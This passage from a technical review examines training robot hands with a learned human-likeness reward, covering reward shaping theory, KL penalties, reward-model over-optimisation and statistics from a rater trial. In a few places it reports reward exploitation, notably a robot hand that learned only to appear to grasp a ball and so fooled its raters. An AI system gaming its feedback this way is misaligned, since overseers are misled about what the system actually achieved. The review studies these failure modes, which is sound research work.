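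(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate potentials cancel. In a long episode, the factor multiplying the last potential shrinks towards zero. For episodes that end, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines the potential of a final state as zero. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and no policy can influence it because it depends only on where the episode starts. Without discounting, a bicycle that rides in a circle gains nothing overall from the added term, because it loses on the way back what it gained on the way out.

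*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also gives a converse to the theorem. Unless the designer knows more about how the environment behaves, any added reward that is not potential-based can make the best policy worse at the original task in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result by showing that potential-based terms remain the only safe additions even given certain kinds of knowledge about the environment. Other researchers have generalised potentials to depend on actions and time, so using actions as input to Ding and colleagues' reward model does not by itself rule out its score.

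The human-likeness term fails the test because its total depends on how the robot moves. Suppose two policies start in the same state, and one scores +0.5 at every step while the other scores −0.4. With γ = 0.96, their discounted totals over a long episode are 12.5 and −10. A potential-based term would give both the same total.

A designer could put the score into potential-based form by using it as the potential, with Φ = w · r_HF. The theorem would then guarantee that the best policies were exactly those that were best for the task alone. A policy that crossed its fingers after the throw would be just as good as one that relaxed them, though the term might still affect which of several equally good policies training found. Potential-based shaping therefore suits a designer who trusts the task reward and wants faster learning. Ding and colleagues want to change which policy is best, so their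 term has to break the theorem's conditions.

Most successful applications of reinforcement learning to robots add simple reward terms without any guarantee that the best policy stays the same, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of humanoid running.

### Rewarding the change in a score

An added reward term can look potential-based without being so. In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) train a four-legged walking robot on scores learned from a language model's comparisons of motions, with no hand-written task reward. The robot's reward is the change in learned score since the previous step, sₜ − sₜ₋₁, where sₜ is the score of the state at step t. They chose this form to speed up learning and improve the final policy.

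The formula closely resembles Ng and colleagues', but it lacks the discount factor. Adding and subtracting γsₜ shows the difference that this makes:

sₜ − sₜ₋₁ = (γsₜ − sₜ₋₁) + (1 − γ)sₜ

The part in brackets is a potential-based term, which does not affect the best policy in episodes that never end. The rest is the score multiplied by 1 − γ. Since *MAPL* has no other reward, this positive factor does not affect the best policy either, so the best policy is the same as if the robot received the plain score at each step. The goal is unchanged, so any benefit must come from easier learning. If the formula had included the discount factor, the robot would have had nothing to optimise.

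If a designer instead adds the change in score to a task reward, the effective weight is w(1 − γ), which is a twenty-fifth of w at γ = 0.96. In the throwing example, a weight of 0.2 would act like 0.008. That is below the threshold of 0.056, so the best policy would be A, the awkward one.

Episodes that end add a further complication. Over N steps, the discounted changes sum to

−s₀ + (1 − γ)(s₁ + γs₂ + … + γᴺ⁻¹s_N) + γᴺs_N

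The final term is what the robot would have earned by holding the last score forever. Ending in a natural pose therefore counts for more than passing through one, especially in short episodes. In a 20-step episode with γ = 0.96, the last score is multiplied by 0.46 (including its share of the middle term), while every earlier score is multiplied by 0.04 or less. For a throw, this would favour a natural final pose over a natural throwing motion. However, a constant added to every score cancels out of the changes, so the arbitrary zero is not a problem in this form.

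### Leaving out the task reward

Researchers who fine-tune language models often train on a learned reward alone and add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from straying far from its starting point. Ding and colleagues tried this objective as well:

J = E[ Σₜ ( r_HF(τₜ) − β log( π(aₜ|sₜ) / π₀(aₜ|sₜ) ) ) ]

Here τₜ is the latest eight-step window, sₜ is now the state at step t, π is the policy in training and π₀ is the policy it started from. β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over π's actions is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π's action probabilities have moved from π₀'s. It is zero when the two policies are the same.

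Nothing in this formula depends on where the ball lands, so the policy keeps its skill only so far as the penalty preserves its old behaviour. In a simulation without randomness, the best policy under this objective gives each whole motion a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(total score/β). Suppose the starting policy is equally likely to make an awkward catch, with an average score of −0.4 per step, and a graceful miss, with an average of +0.5. Over 100 steps the totals differ by 90, so with β = 20, the value Ding and colleagues used, the graceful miss becomes e⁴·⁵, or about 90, times as likely as the catch. Over 20 steps it becomes only 2.5 times as likely, and over 600 steps more than 500 billion times. A penalty that preserves skill in a short task may therefore fail to do so in a long one.

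The KL divergence also counts changes in behaviour equally whether or not they affect the task. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the reward, while very small, targeted changes can alter behaviour a great deal. A throwing hand that releases the ball slightly late may barely increase the penalty yet make the catch impossible.

This objective makes more sense for language models, where the reward model usually scores how well the response does its job. Ding and colleagues' reward model scores only finger movement, and when they used this objective, human-likeness scores rose while task performance collapsed. Under the combined reward, a robot that moves gracefully but misses the object still doesn't get the task reward for catching it.

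### Maximising the score instead of human-likeness

In all these formulas, H is the reward model's average score, which may differ from how people would judge the motion. Training favours any motion that scores highly, including motion that the model overrates by mistake. As training continues, the score can keep rising while the motion stops improving or gets worse. Researchers call this *over-optimisation* and often link it to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

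Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. They let a large reward model stand in for people and treated its scores as the truth. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and policies then trained on the smaller models' scores. The true score first rose and then fell. With PPO it followed the curve

true score = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). It returns to the starting policy's score when d is about 2.7 times as large, so a policy that travels far enough past the peak loses everything it had gained. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It made the policy settle sooner but did not improve the true score at any given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

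Gao and colleagues suggest two main causes. The first is noise in the scores. If the score is the true value plus an independent error, picking high scores partly means picking lucky errors. When both are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of the apparent gain is real. This slows progress but does not reverse it. The second cause is extrapolation, to which they attribute most of the fall in true quality. A feature that correlates with quality in the labelled examples may stop doing so beyond them. Answer length is an example in language models. In hands, it might be a slight curl of the fingers, which looks relaxed but becomes a clenched fist if the policy exaggerates it beyond any motion the raters saw.

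Over-optimisation also occurs outside language models. Karwowski and colleagues studied small artificial environments, each with a true reward and a series of imperfect substitutes. In 19.3 per cent of their experiments, the true return rose and then fell as they optimised the substitute more strongly. In their geometric explanation, changing the policy in a direction that improves the substitute usually improves the true reward too at first. Eventually the policy reaches the limit of what is achievable in that direction and has to turn along the boundary, which may lower the true reward while still raising the substitute. Their substitutes were mixtures of the true reward and a random one, so the 19.3 per cent doesn't estimate how often this happens with reward models trained on labels.

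Recent work asks how much improvement a given number of labels can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model training as a choice among many candidates whose true scores are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the share of candidates that are relevant to a given request. They prove that the average gain in true score is at most

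σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit, so once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise the limit. With p = 1, the limit from the labels is 3.9σ for 1,000 comparisons and 4.2σ for 4,000, so quadrupling the labels raises it by only 9 per cent. Ding and colleagues had 1,000 comparisons after their first round and 4,000 after their fourth. Hand motions are not independent, since similar motions tend to get similar scores, and the experiments that support the formula used language models, so the slow growth with M is more likely to carry over than the exact figures.

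A reward model may also fall well short of such a ceiling. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Ding and colleagues' inputs are much simpler than text, so their reward model may need fewer comparisons. But Gao and colleagues found that training on the same comparisons four times didn't improve the reward model, while training on four times as many comparisons did. So cutting each recording into hundreds of windows and training on them for thousands of passes probably can't replace additional human judgements.

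### What bounds, small weights and fresh labels prevent

Bounded scores and a small weight protect the task. Suppose π is the best policy for the combined reward and π* is the best for the task alone. Since π has the larger weighted sum,

T(π*) − T(π) ≤ w · (H(π) − H(π*)) ≤ 2w

The last step holds because two scores between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2. With α = 0.2 and one hand, the best policy therefore loses at most 0.4c per step, or 40 per cent of the average task reward, however wrong the reward model is. This bound applies only to the best policy, which PPO may not find, and to task reward, which isn't the same as success. If success requires the ball to come within a fixed distance of its target, a small loss of reward could turn many catches into misses.

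Neither measure protects the appearance of the motion. A grotesque pose that the model wrongly scores at +1 earns as much reward from the term as a perfectly natural one. A small weight doesn't help where the task reward doesn't depend on the movement, as with the fingers after a throw. The policy can then exploit the model's errors while losing almost no task reward, and Ding and colleagues introduced the term for these same moments. A smaller weight will slow the exploitation because the term has less influence on each update, but longer training can make up for that.

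Fresh labels address extrapolation more directly. If a policy discovers the clenched fist, raters see it in the next round and can reject it. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds raises the final true score by b · d · log k, assuming that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. Four rounds would then raise the score by about 1.39bd. The estimate applies only to the part of the curve that bends downwards, so new rounds do not remove the loss from noisy scores.

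*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds in simulation, again using one reward model as the ground truth. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared. Restarting from the original policy in each round was the most robust approach, though somewhat less flexible. Ding and colleagues instead continue from the previous round's policies, so a flaw can persist until the raters penalise it. They also stop after the fourth round. Their raters judged the policies trained on the last reward model, but only as an evaluation, so any faults they noticed went uncorrected.

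Some errors would remain after any number of rounds. For example, the reward model would still fail to penalise jerky swings of the whole hand, because it does not receive the movement of the hand's base. Karwowski and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that optimising a reward that omits relevant features can, under certain assumptions, lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes. The task reward and its penalty on actions restrain the policy somewhat here, but they were not designed to judge how natural a swing looks.

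The raters can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments leave out any gap between the labels people give and what they want. They mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. The raters mistook this for a real grasp, and more labels from the same viewpoint would probably have reinforced the mistake.

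## The trial on 21 hand tasks: human-likeness gained and success lost

To test whether the human-likeness term improved the motion, Ding and colleagues showed their five raters pairs of videos of the same task. One video showed an *original* policy, trained on the task reward alone, and the other showed a *tuned* policy, trained further on the combined reward. The raters chose the more human-like motion or answered "Not Sure". They made about 500 judgements on the 17 training tasks after the first round, another 500 on the same tasks after the fourth, and 500 on four new tasks without labels.

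### The raters' choices

| Comparison | Preferred tuned | Preferred original | Not Sure | Tuned share of clear choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 training tasks, round one | 25.1% | 22.2% | 52.7% | 53% ± 6 |
| 17 training tasks, round four | 35.7% | 13.4% | 50.9% | 73% ± 6 |
| 4 new tasks, round four | 24.9% | 13.0% | 62.1% | 66% ± 7 |

The last column leaves out the unsure answers. Its margins are about two standard errors, calculated as if every judgement were independent. They are probably too narrow, because the same five people made all the judgements.

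After one round, the clear choices split almost evenly, and Ding and colleagues accept that a single round may have no significant effect. After four rounds, the tuned policies won nearly three-quarters of the clear choices. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, we would expect that split between motions whose scores differ by about 1 point.

Ding and colleagues put the final gain at 22.3%. This is the difference, in percentage points, between the share of comparisons the tuned policy won (35.7%) and the share it lost (13.4%), with a margin of error of about 6 points either way. It does not mean that the motion became 22% more human-like, because choices between two videos cannot measure that. The same calculation gives a lead of 2.9 points after round one, well within its margin of error, and 11.9 points on the new tasks.

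The trial can't show why four rounds worked when one did not. By round four, the reward model had four times as many labels, some of them on motions that earlier reward models had encouraged. The policies had also trained much longer on the combined reward. Any of these changes alone might have been enough.

About half the answers were "Not Sure", and that share hardly changed between the first round and the last. If those raters had had to choose and had split evenly, the tuned policies would have won about 61 per cent of the final comparisons on the training tasks and 56 per cent on the new ones. With "Not Sure" as an option, a person shown one pair of videos would have picked the tuned motion as better only about one time in three. A "Not Sure" answer is also hard to interpret, since a rater might give it when both hands look natural or when both look contorted.

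*Residual Reward Models* (2025), a study of preference learning for robots, asked five volunteers to avoid ties and showed them each clip's total task reward as a tiebreaker. In comparisons like the one illustrated in the paper, most volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower reward, because motion that scores well can look clumsy. Task reward would be a poor tiebreaker for human-likeness, since the labels are supposed to capture what the task reward leaves out. Asking how confident the rater is, or offering "both natural" and "both unnatural" as separate answers, would have been more informative.

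### Differences between tasks

The tuned policies' lead varies widely from task to task. The table shows this lead, in percentage points, after each round for nine of the 17 training tasks.

| Task | Preferred tuned, round four | Preferred original, round four | Lead, round one | Lead, round four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapping a pen (Pen) | 74% | 0% | +14 | +74 |
| Handing over (HandOver) | 55% | 3% | −7 | +52 |
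| Pushing a block (PushBlock) | 48% | 7% | +8 | +41 |
| Opening a door outwards (DoorOpenOutward) | 48% | 15% | +24 | +33 |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap (BottleCap) | 43% | 14% | 0 | +29 |
| Catching, hands side by side (CatchAbreast) | 33% | 7% | −26 | +26 |
| Catching two objects (TwoCatchUnderarm) | 27% | 23% | −5 | +4 |
| Catching from an upright hand (CatchOver2Underarm) | 26% | 26% | +20 | 0 |
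| Picking up and placing (GraspAndPlace) | 26% | 29% | −8 | −3 |

The 500 judgements cover 17 tasks, so each row is based on about 30. The percentages for Pen match 20 wins for the tuned policies, no losses and seven unsure answers, while those for GraspAndPlace match eight wins, nine losses and 14 unsure answers. One different answer could therefore have produced a tie on GraspAndPlace or put the tuned policies ahead.

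With only about 30 judgements per task, the leads should scatter with a standard deviation of 12 or 13 points even if tuning had the same effect on every task. In round one they scattered by 14 points, so the apparent success on one task and failure on another may be just noise. By round four the scatter had grown to 20 points, so some tasks probably did benefit more than others. Without the two best tasks, Pen and HandOver, the average lead across the remaining 15 is still about 18 points.

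Counting tasks instead of judgements gives a rough check that does not assume the answers within a task are independent. After round one the tuned policies led on seven tasks, trailed on eight and tied on two. After round four they led on 15, trailed on one and tied on one. If a fair coin decided each of the 16 untied tasks, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 1 would occur about once in 2,000 tries.

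The differences between tasks may arise because the reward model receives finger movement but not the motion of the whole hand. The base of the hand stays fixed in only two tasks, HandOver and ShadowHand (a single hand turning an object to a target orientation), so nearly everything a rater sees the robot do in them is finger movement. The average lead was 38 points on these two tasks and 21 on the other 15. The four weakest results all came from catching or placing objects, where the motion of the whole hand matters more. The pattern is only suggestive, because Pen, which had the best result, also has moving hands.

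### Tasks without labels

The four new tasks were throwing a pen between hands held side by side (CatchAbreastPen), throwing a pen underarm (CatchUnderarmPen), throwing two objects between hands held side by side (TwoCatchAbreast), and picking up and placing an egg (GraspAndPlaceEgg). The raters had labelled no motions from these tasks, so the reward model had to apply what it had learned from other tasks. Each policy still trained on its own task's reward.

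All four tasks are variations on training tasks, with a different object or a different combination of throw and object. They test whether the score carries over to a new object in a familiar movement, but not whether it carries over to a new skill, such as typing or tying a knot.

At first sight the score carried over only in part, because the lead fell from 22 points to 12. The choice of tasks may explain most of this:

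| New task | Lead | Closest training task | Lead on that task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatchAbreastPen | +24 | CatchAbreast | +26 |
| TwoCatchAbreast | +10 | CatchAbreast, TwoCatchUnderarm | +26, +4 |
| CatchUnderarmPen | +9 | CatchUnderarm | +7 |
| GraspAndPlaceEgg | +6 | GraspAndPlace | −3 |

If TwoCatchAbreast is matched to the average of its two relatives, the related training tasks have an average lead of about 11 points, almost the same as the new tasks. Catching and placing tasks gained little from tuning even when raters had labelled them. The average for the related tasks has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the lack of labels may have caused a moderate loss, but there is no sign of one in these figures. The results support the task-agnostic design better than the drop in the headline number suggests.

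### The loss of success

Ding and colleagues also found that the average success rate on the 17 training tasks fell from 0.55 for the original policies to 0.47 for the tuned ones, a loss of about one success in seven. On the four new tasks, the average barely changed, going from 0.48 to 0.47.

A reward for human-like motion will probably reduce task performance when the most effective motion looks unnatural. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot learning to walk fast. A reward for walking like a human might stop it from discovering a faster gait that no human uses.

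However, one task, ShadowHand, accounts for about two fifths of the measured loss. Its success figure fell from 0.98 to 0.40, which lowers the average across the 17 tasks by 0.034. Without ShadowHand, the averages would be roughly 0.52 and 0.47, a loss of 5 points instead of 8.

The original ShadowHand figure can't be an ordinary success rate. Ding and colleagues give it as 0.98 ± 0.94, where the second number is the spread between policies. For values between 0 and 1 with a mean of m, the standard deviation is at most √(m(1 − m)). With a mean of 0.98, that limit is 0.14, or slightly more in a small sample, so a spread of 0.94 requires some values well above 1.

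The figure is most likely a count of successes. The ShadowHand simulator code that Lee, Hong and Agrawal reprint adds 1 to a running total each time the hand reaches its goal, and one attempt can include several goals, so values above 1 are normal. *Isaac Gym*, the paper on the simulator that the hand benchmark uses, describes Shadow Hand policies that achieved 20 and 40 consecutive successes. If Ding and colleagues used such a count, the original policies reached about one target per attempt on average, with some reaching none and others two or more. The fall to 0.40 would still be a loss of skill, but a count does not belong in an average with 16 success rates.

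The loss on the other 16 tasks is uncertain too. When Ding and colleagues compared ways of making policies diverse, success rates varied between policies with standard deviations of 23 to 39 points. If each average here comes from ten policies per task with a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between the two overall averages has a standard error of about 3 points, and the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 12 points. Tuning probably lowered success rates, but the trial does not establish by how much.

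### The baseline and the raters

The tuned policies appear to have trained for longer than the original ones. Each original policy trained for 20,000 episodes, and four rounds of tuning at 5,000 episodes each would double that. Ding and colleagues do not report giving the original policies the same extra training, so the comparison may measure the effect of longer training as well as that of the human-likeness term.

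Extra training could affect success and human-likeness differently. More practice on the task reward would normally raise the success rate, so the original policies might have widened their lead on success if they had continued training. The human-likeness term could therefore have reduced success by more than the measured loss. Longer training might also make the original policies look more human-like, because the task reward includes a small penalty on large actions and a policy that has mastered a task can gradually remove unnecessary movement. The result after round one is mild evidence against this, since 5,000 additional episodes made no visible difference even with the human-likeness term, but it can't rule out an effect over 20,000. To settle the matter, researchers could continue training the original policies for the same number of episodes with the weight α set to zero, then ask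 raters to compare them with the tuned ones.

The five people who supplied the training labels also judged the outcome. The policies were trained to satisfy a reward model that had learned these people's preferences, so if the five happened to dislike some harmless finger position, the policies would learn to avoid it and the same people would then approve. The trial shows that the method can move a policy towards the preferences of the people who supplied the labels, but not whether other people would agree. A new panel could have tested this in less than three hours, since 500 judgements take 10 to 20 seconds each.

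Having only five raters also limits what the trial can show about people in general, however many videos each rater watches. Even if all five preferred the tuned policies overall, this could be chance, because five raters would all lean the same way one time in 16 if people in general were equally likely to lean either way. The small margins in the first table describe only how well the trial measured these five raters.

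Some possible biases would have reduced the tuned policies' lead. For example, if raters marked a motion down for dropping the object, the tuned policies would have been marked down more often because they had a lower success rate. Failed attempts are therefore not a good explanation for the lead.

### Torque and energy penalties

The human-likeness term requires thousands of labels, so it should do better than a penalty that an engineer can write in a few minutes. Ding and colleagues tested this on CatchOver2Underarm, HandOver, BottleCap and Pen. They trained five policies per task for 20,000 episodes with two penalties added to the task reward. One was proportional to ‖τ‖², the sum of squared joint torques. The other penalised energy use and was proportional to mechanical power, τ · q̇, where q̇ contains the joint speeds. They set the coefficients to 0.01 and 0.02 times the scale of the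 task reward.

Average success was 0.71 for the original policies, 0.69 with the reward model and 0.45 with the penalties. The penalised policies never succeeded on BottleCap, so they averaged 0.60 on the other three tasks. Ding and colleagues call the overall loss a 26% drop, but this is again a difference in percentage points. The penalties reduced the original policies' success rate by more than a third.

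The penalised hands made fewer unnecessary movements but became stiff. On BottleCap, the fingers that should have twisted the cap stayed almost straight throughout. The penalty formulas may explain this. A joint that doesn't move uses no mechanical power, and a simulated finger needs little torque when its commanded angle is close to its actual one, so a policy can avoid most of the power and torque penalties by keeping the fingers still. Unscrewing a cap requires the fingers to press, turn, release and press again, and every part of that cycle incurs some penalty. If the penalties apply from the start of training, a policy may learn to keep still before it discovers how much reward it could earn by turning the cap.

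On the other tasks, the penalties failed to remove the odd poses. Fingers still twisted around one another in CatchOver2Underarm and stretched out strangely in HandOver and Pen. This makes sense because a crossed finger resting in place needs no more power than a relaxed one. Ding and colleagues expect human-like motion to use little energy, but an energy penalty alone isn't a substitute for the raters' judgement, at least at the strength they tried.

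The comparison is not quite fair. Ding and colleagues give results for only one pair of coefficients, and penalties a tenth as strong might not have reduced success on BottleCap. They also judged how the penalised motions looked by watching recordings themselves, without a preference trial like the one for the reward model. The four tasks also favour the reward model. Its average lead on them was 39 points, compared with 23 points when all 17 tasks count equally, and it lowered success on them by only 2 points instead of 8.

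More specific penalties can do better. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) describes earlier work that discouraged particular behaviours, such as spinning and shaking, as effective but laborious, because someone has to identify and define each unwanted behaviour. An engineer could probably write a penalty on crossed fingers for a hand, but with labels nobody has to list the faults in advance.

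### The tasks that dropped out

Ding and colleagues discarded three of the benchmark's 20 tasks after the first round, so the averages leave them out. The reasons for discarding them show where the method stops working.

For Kettle and DoorCloseOutward, PPO never found a good way to do the task, even with an exploration bonus. Ding and colleagues think further rounds with the reward model would be unlikely to help. The reward model receives only finger angles and commands, so it can't reward a policy for moving a hand towards a kettle's handle or for getting a door nearly shut. It could still help if human-like finger positions happened to suit the handle, but a policy could also score well by moving its fingers in a human-like way without touching anything.

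SwingCup failed because its policies never produced a human-like motion for the raters to prefer. A reward model trained only on awkward motions can learn only which is least bad, so it does little to push a policy toward an entirely different technique. A recorded human demonstration could supply the missing example, but it would require the equipment and retargeting that the preference method was meant to avoid.

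Removing these tasks was reasonable, since labeling hopeless attempts would have wasted the raters' time. But it limits the results to tasks on which the robot could already produce some acceptable motion. If the three tasks had stayed in and shown no gain, the lead after round four would have been about 19 points.

### The test on a real hand

Ding and colleagues also ran policies on a physical Shadow Hand attached to a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. They had only one hand and one arm, but this mattered less because the reward model scores each hand separately. The tasks were Pen and Relocate, and Relocate was not among the 21 simulated tasks. The controller sent commands to the arm and hand 10 times a second, less than half the rate in simulation.

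The policies went from simulation to the robot without further training. Welte and Rayyes take this as a sign that the method is robust to the *reality gap*, the mismatch between a simulator and the physical world. The evidence for this is thin, because Ding and colleagues show only eight picture sequences, two from tuned policies and two from baseline policies on each task. The sequences show that both kinds of policy can run on real hardware, but they are too few to estimate a success rate, and readers can't tell how typical they are.

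Pen also had the largest gain in simulation, so we can infer little from it about how tasks with smaller gains would transfer. A more informative test would have included a catching task, where small timing errors matter, and would have asked raters to judge the real videos without knowing which policy produced them. Measurements of motor current and joint wear on a physical hand would also have directly tested the claim that human-like movement saves energy and spares the joints.

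### Later trials of similar methods

No published study appears to have repeated the trial with new raters. Welte and Rayyes surveyed the field in August 2025 and listed only seven works in which people interactively guided the learning of dexterous robot hands. Only Ding and colleagues' work aimed at human-like motion. The others had goals such as finding a stable grasp or correcting a robot's mistakes. Welte and Rayyes partly attributed the small number of works to the cost and limited availability of suitable hands, but that can't fully explain why the trial hasn't been replicated, because its main part ran in simulation.

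The nearest comparisons come from other kinds of robot. In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, users preferred the new method's behaviours to those of competing methods 76 per cent of the time. That is close to the 73 per cent of clear choices that favoured the tuned hands, but the two figures measure different things. The four-legged robot's users were choosing how expressively it should walk, and they compared the new method with other methods for adjusting its behaviour. The tuned hands were compared with policies that nobody had tried to make human-like.

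*How to Peel with a Knife* (2026) uses human judgement to improve a robot's peeling. People score how the peel looks, and a small network learns to predict the scores from the robot's observations and actions. The researchers then freeze the original policy and train a second one that only adds corrections to its actions. This keeps the original skill available and might also limit the loss of success for robot hands, although large corrections could still spoil a catch. Because people score the peel rather than the motion, the scores don't show whether people would find the motion more natural.

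Later work does not settle whether better-looking motion lowers success either. The labels for *CLIFT* combine how the motion looks with whether it succeeds, so a gain in one can't be separated from a loss in the other. *Towards Affordance-Aware Robotic Dexterous Grasping with Human-like Priors* (2025), which also uses a simulated Shadow Hand, comes closer by reporting both success rates and a human-likeness score. But it gives no human-likeness score for its plain PPO baseline, which succeeded on 24.3 per cent of familiar objects and 17.2 per cent of objects from new categories, so we don't know how natural the hand looked before the researchers tried to improve it.

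## Experiments on how to weight and combine the two rewards

The trial on 21 hand tasks combined the two rewards in only one way, so a different weight or kind of combination might have reduced the drop in success. Ding and colleagues tried a few alternatives on a handful of tasks. Later researchers have tried others on robot arms, four-legged robots and humanoids.

### Replacing the task reward with a KL penalty

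Ding and colleagues first compared two objectives on three tasks: handing an object over, catching with the hands side by side, and catching two objects. They trained one group of policies on the combined reward with α = 0.2, and the other on the human-likeness score alone, with a KL penalty of strength β = 20. Under the combined reward, both the task reward and the human-likeness score rose. Under the second objective, the human-likeness score rose higher, but the task reward stayed very small throughout training. Larger values of β gave similar results.

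That last result is odd, because a strong enough KL penalty stops a policy from changing. If the starting policies could already catch, raising β far enough should have preserved the catch. Either the larger values were too small, or the starting policies had little skill to preserve. The second explanation would also fit a task reward that stayed low instead of starting high and falling. Ding and colleagues show only learning curves for this comparison and do not say how skilled the starting policies were, so the result is weaker evidence against the KL penalty than it first appears.

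Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *FDPP*, had much more success with a similar objective. They started from *diffusion policies*, which turn random numbers into a short sequence of actions by removing noise step by step. These policies had learned their tasks by imitating human demonstrations. For each new preference, a person compared 1,024 pairs of single moments from the robot's attempts, and a reward model learned from the answers. PPO then raised the learned score, with a KL penalty and no task reward. (The printed formula adds the KL term instead of subtracting it, but the text describes a penalty.)

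Chen and colleagues used two tasks. In one, the robot pushed a T-shaped block onto a target, and the preference was to keep the robot's tip out of one corner of the workspace. In the other, a robot arm stacked a red block on a green one, and they separately tested preferences for centring the blocks and for lining up their edges.

| Preference | Change in the preferred feature | Success before | Success after |
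|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the corner | Attempts avoiding it: 0% to 100% | 98% | 90% |
| Centre the blocks | Final offset: 3.9 cm to 0.9 cm | 88% | 92% |
| Line up the edges | Final angle: 33° to 21° | 88% | 96% |

The text describes the first row's figures as the share of attempts that entered the corner, but they make sense only as the share that avoided it. The changes in success are small. All the rates are even percentages, which would fit 50 attempts per policy. The fall from 98 to 90 per cent would then be four attempts, and the rise from 88 to 92 per cent would be two. Even so, success did not collapse as it did in Ding and colleagues' experiment.

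The most obvious difference is that the diffusion policies were already skilled, so staying close to them meant staying close to a good solution. The stacking preferences also agreed with the task, since a well-centred block is less likely to fall off. A score for finger movement doesn't indicate whether the robot caught the ball. Success fell where the preference conflicted with the task. The robot had to take a detour to avoid the corner, and the average attempt grew from 58 steps to 120.

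Task length may also matter, since the penalty in Ding and colleagues' objective can fail to preserve skill in a long task. The *FDPP* formula avoids this by crediting each short sequence of actions only with the scores of the states reached during it, and applying the KL penalty over the same sequence. A longer task therefore doesn't give the preference more weight relative to the penalty, although a robot can still drift into unfamiliar situations as small changes accumulate.

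The KL penalty still needs a weight. When Chen and colleagues made the weight small in the block-pushing task, the policy followed the preference but lost much of its skill. When they made it large, the policy barely changed. In the stacking tasks, the effect of the weight was less regular. They didn't try adding a task reward, so we can't tell from their results which approach is better. A KL penalty is a natural choice when a robot has learned from demonstrations and nobody has written a task reward. Robot hands trained by reinforcement learning already have a task reward, and discarding it would remove the only direct measure of whether the hand is doing its job.

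### The size of the added term

In a second experiment, Ding and colleagues kept the combined reward and varied the weight α, both with the adaptive scale c and with c set to 1. A small α with the adaptive scale usually gave the highest success rates, with fairly high human-likeness scores. The weight mattered less than whether they used the combined reward or the KL penalty. It isn't clear which tasks these results cover, because the text lists handing over, stacking blocks and unscrewing a bottle cap, while the caption to the learning curves lists only handing over and side-by-side catching.

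The experiment also doesn't show that the improvement came from adapting the scale. In a catching task, c stays below 1, so the same α gives a smaller weight with the adaptive scale than without it. The adaptive version may have kept a higher success rate only because its human-likeness term was smaller. A fairer test would fix the weight at the value the adaptive version settles on, or use a task such as lifting a pot, where a good policy earns more than 1 per step and the adaptive scale makes the term larger.

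This experiment measures human-likeness by the reward model's score, which the policies may have learned to exploit. Ding and colleagues did not ask their raters to compare policies trained with different weights, so the experiment can show how the weight affects success but not how it affects the way the motion looks.

### Setting a minimum for task performance

A designer usually has a clearer idea of how much performance the robot can afford to lose than of how many points a natural movement is worth. Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, built a method called ConsMimic around the first quantity. It solves

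maximise V_style, subject to V_task ≥ f · V*

V_style and V_task are the policy's expected returns from the style and task rewards. V* is the best task return reached so far in training, and f is a fraction the designer chooses. With f = 0.9, the robot may give up at most 10 per cent of its best task return to increase its style return.

Nobody knows the best achievable return in advance, so training begins with the task reward alone. The average return of the resulting policy becomes the first value of V*. Training then adds the style reward, and V* rises whenever a later policy does better, so the target is always a return that some policy has already achieved.

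A number called a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, enforces the minimum. With a step size η, a gradient step changes it as follows:

λ ← max(0, λ − η(V_task − f · V*))

Suppose V* is 100 and f is 0.9, so the minimum is 90. If the current policy earns 80, λ rises by 10η and the task reward counts for more. If it earns 95, λ falls by 5η and the style reward counts for more.

Two separate *critics*, networks that predict future reward, provide an advantage for the task and another for style. Wen and colleagues rescale each advantage to a standard range and combine them:

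A = σ(λ) · A_task + (1 − σ(λ)) · A_style, where σ(λ) = 1/(1 + e^−λ)

The weight of style relative to the task is then e^−λ, which is 1 when λ is 0 and about 0.14 when λ is 2. If λ never falls below zero, as the formula requires, style can never have more weight than the task, however far the policy is above its minimum. Wen and colleagues use this bounded form because it makes training more stable, though they accept that it may miss the exact optimum.

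With rescaled advantages, adding a constant to every task reward in episodes of fixed length no longer changes the balance between the two rewards within an update, as it did with Ding and colleagues' adaptive scale. But the constraint still depends on the reward's arbitrary zero point, because it is set at 90 per cent of V*. In the pot-lifting task, where a perfect lift earns about 3.2 per step, a 10 per cent loss would let the pot hang about 0.1 units from its target at every step. If V* were negative, say −10, then f = 0.9 would require a return of −9, which is better than the best so far. A designer would have to choose the zero point with the constraint in mind.

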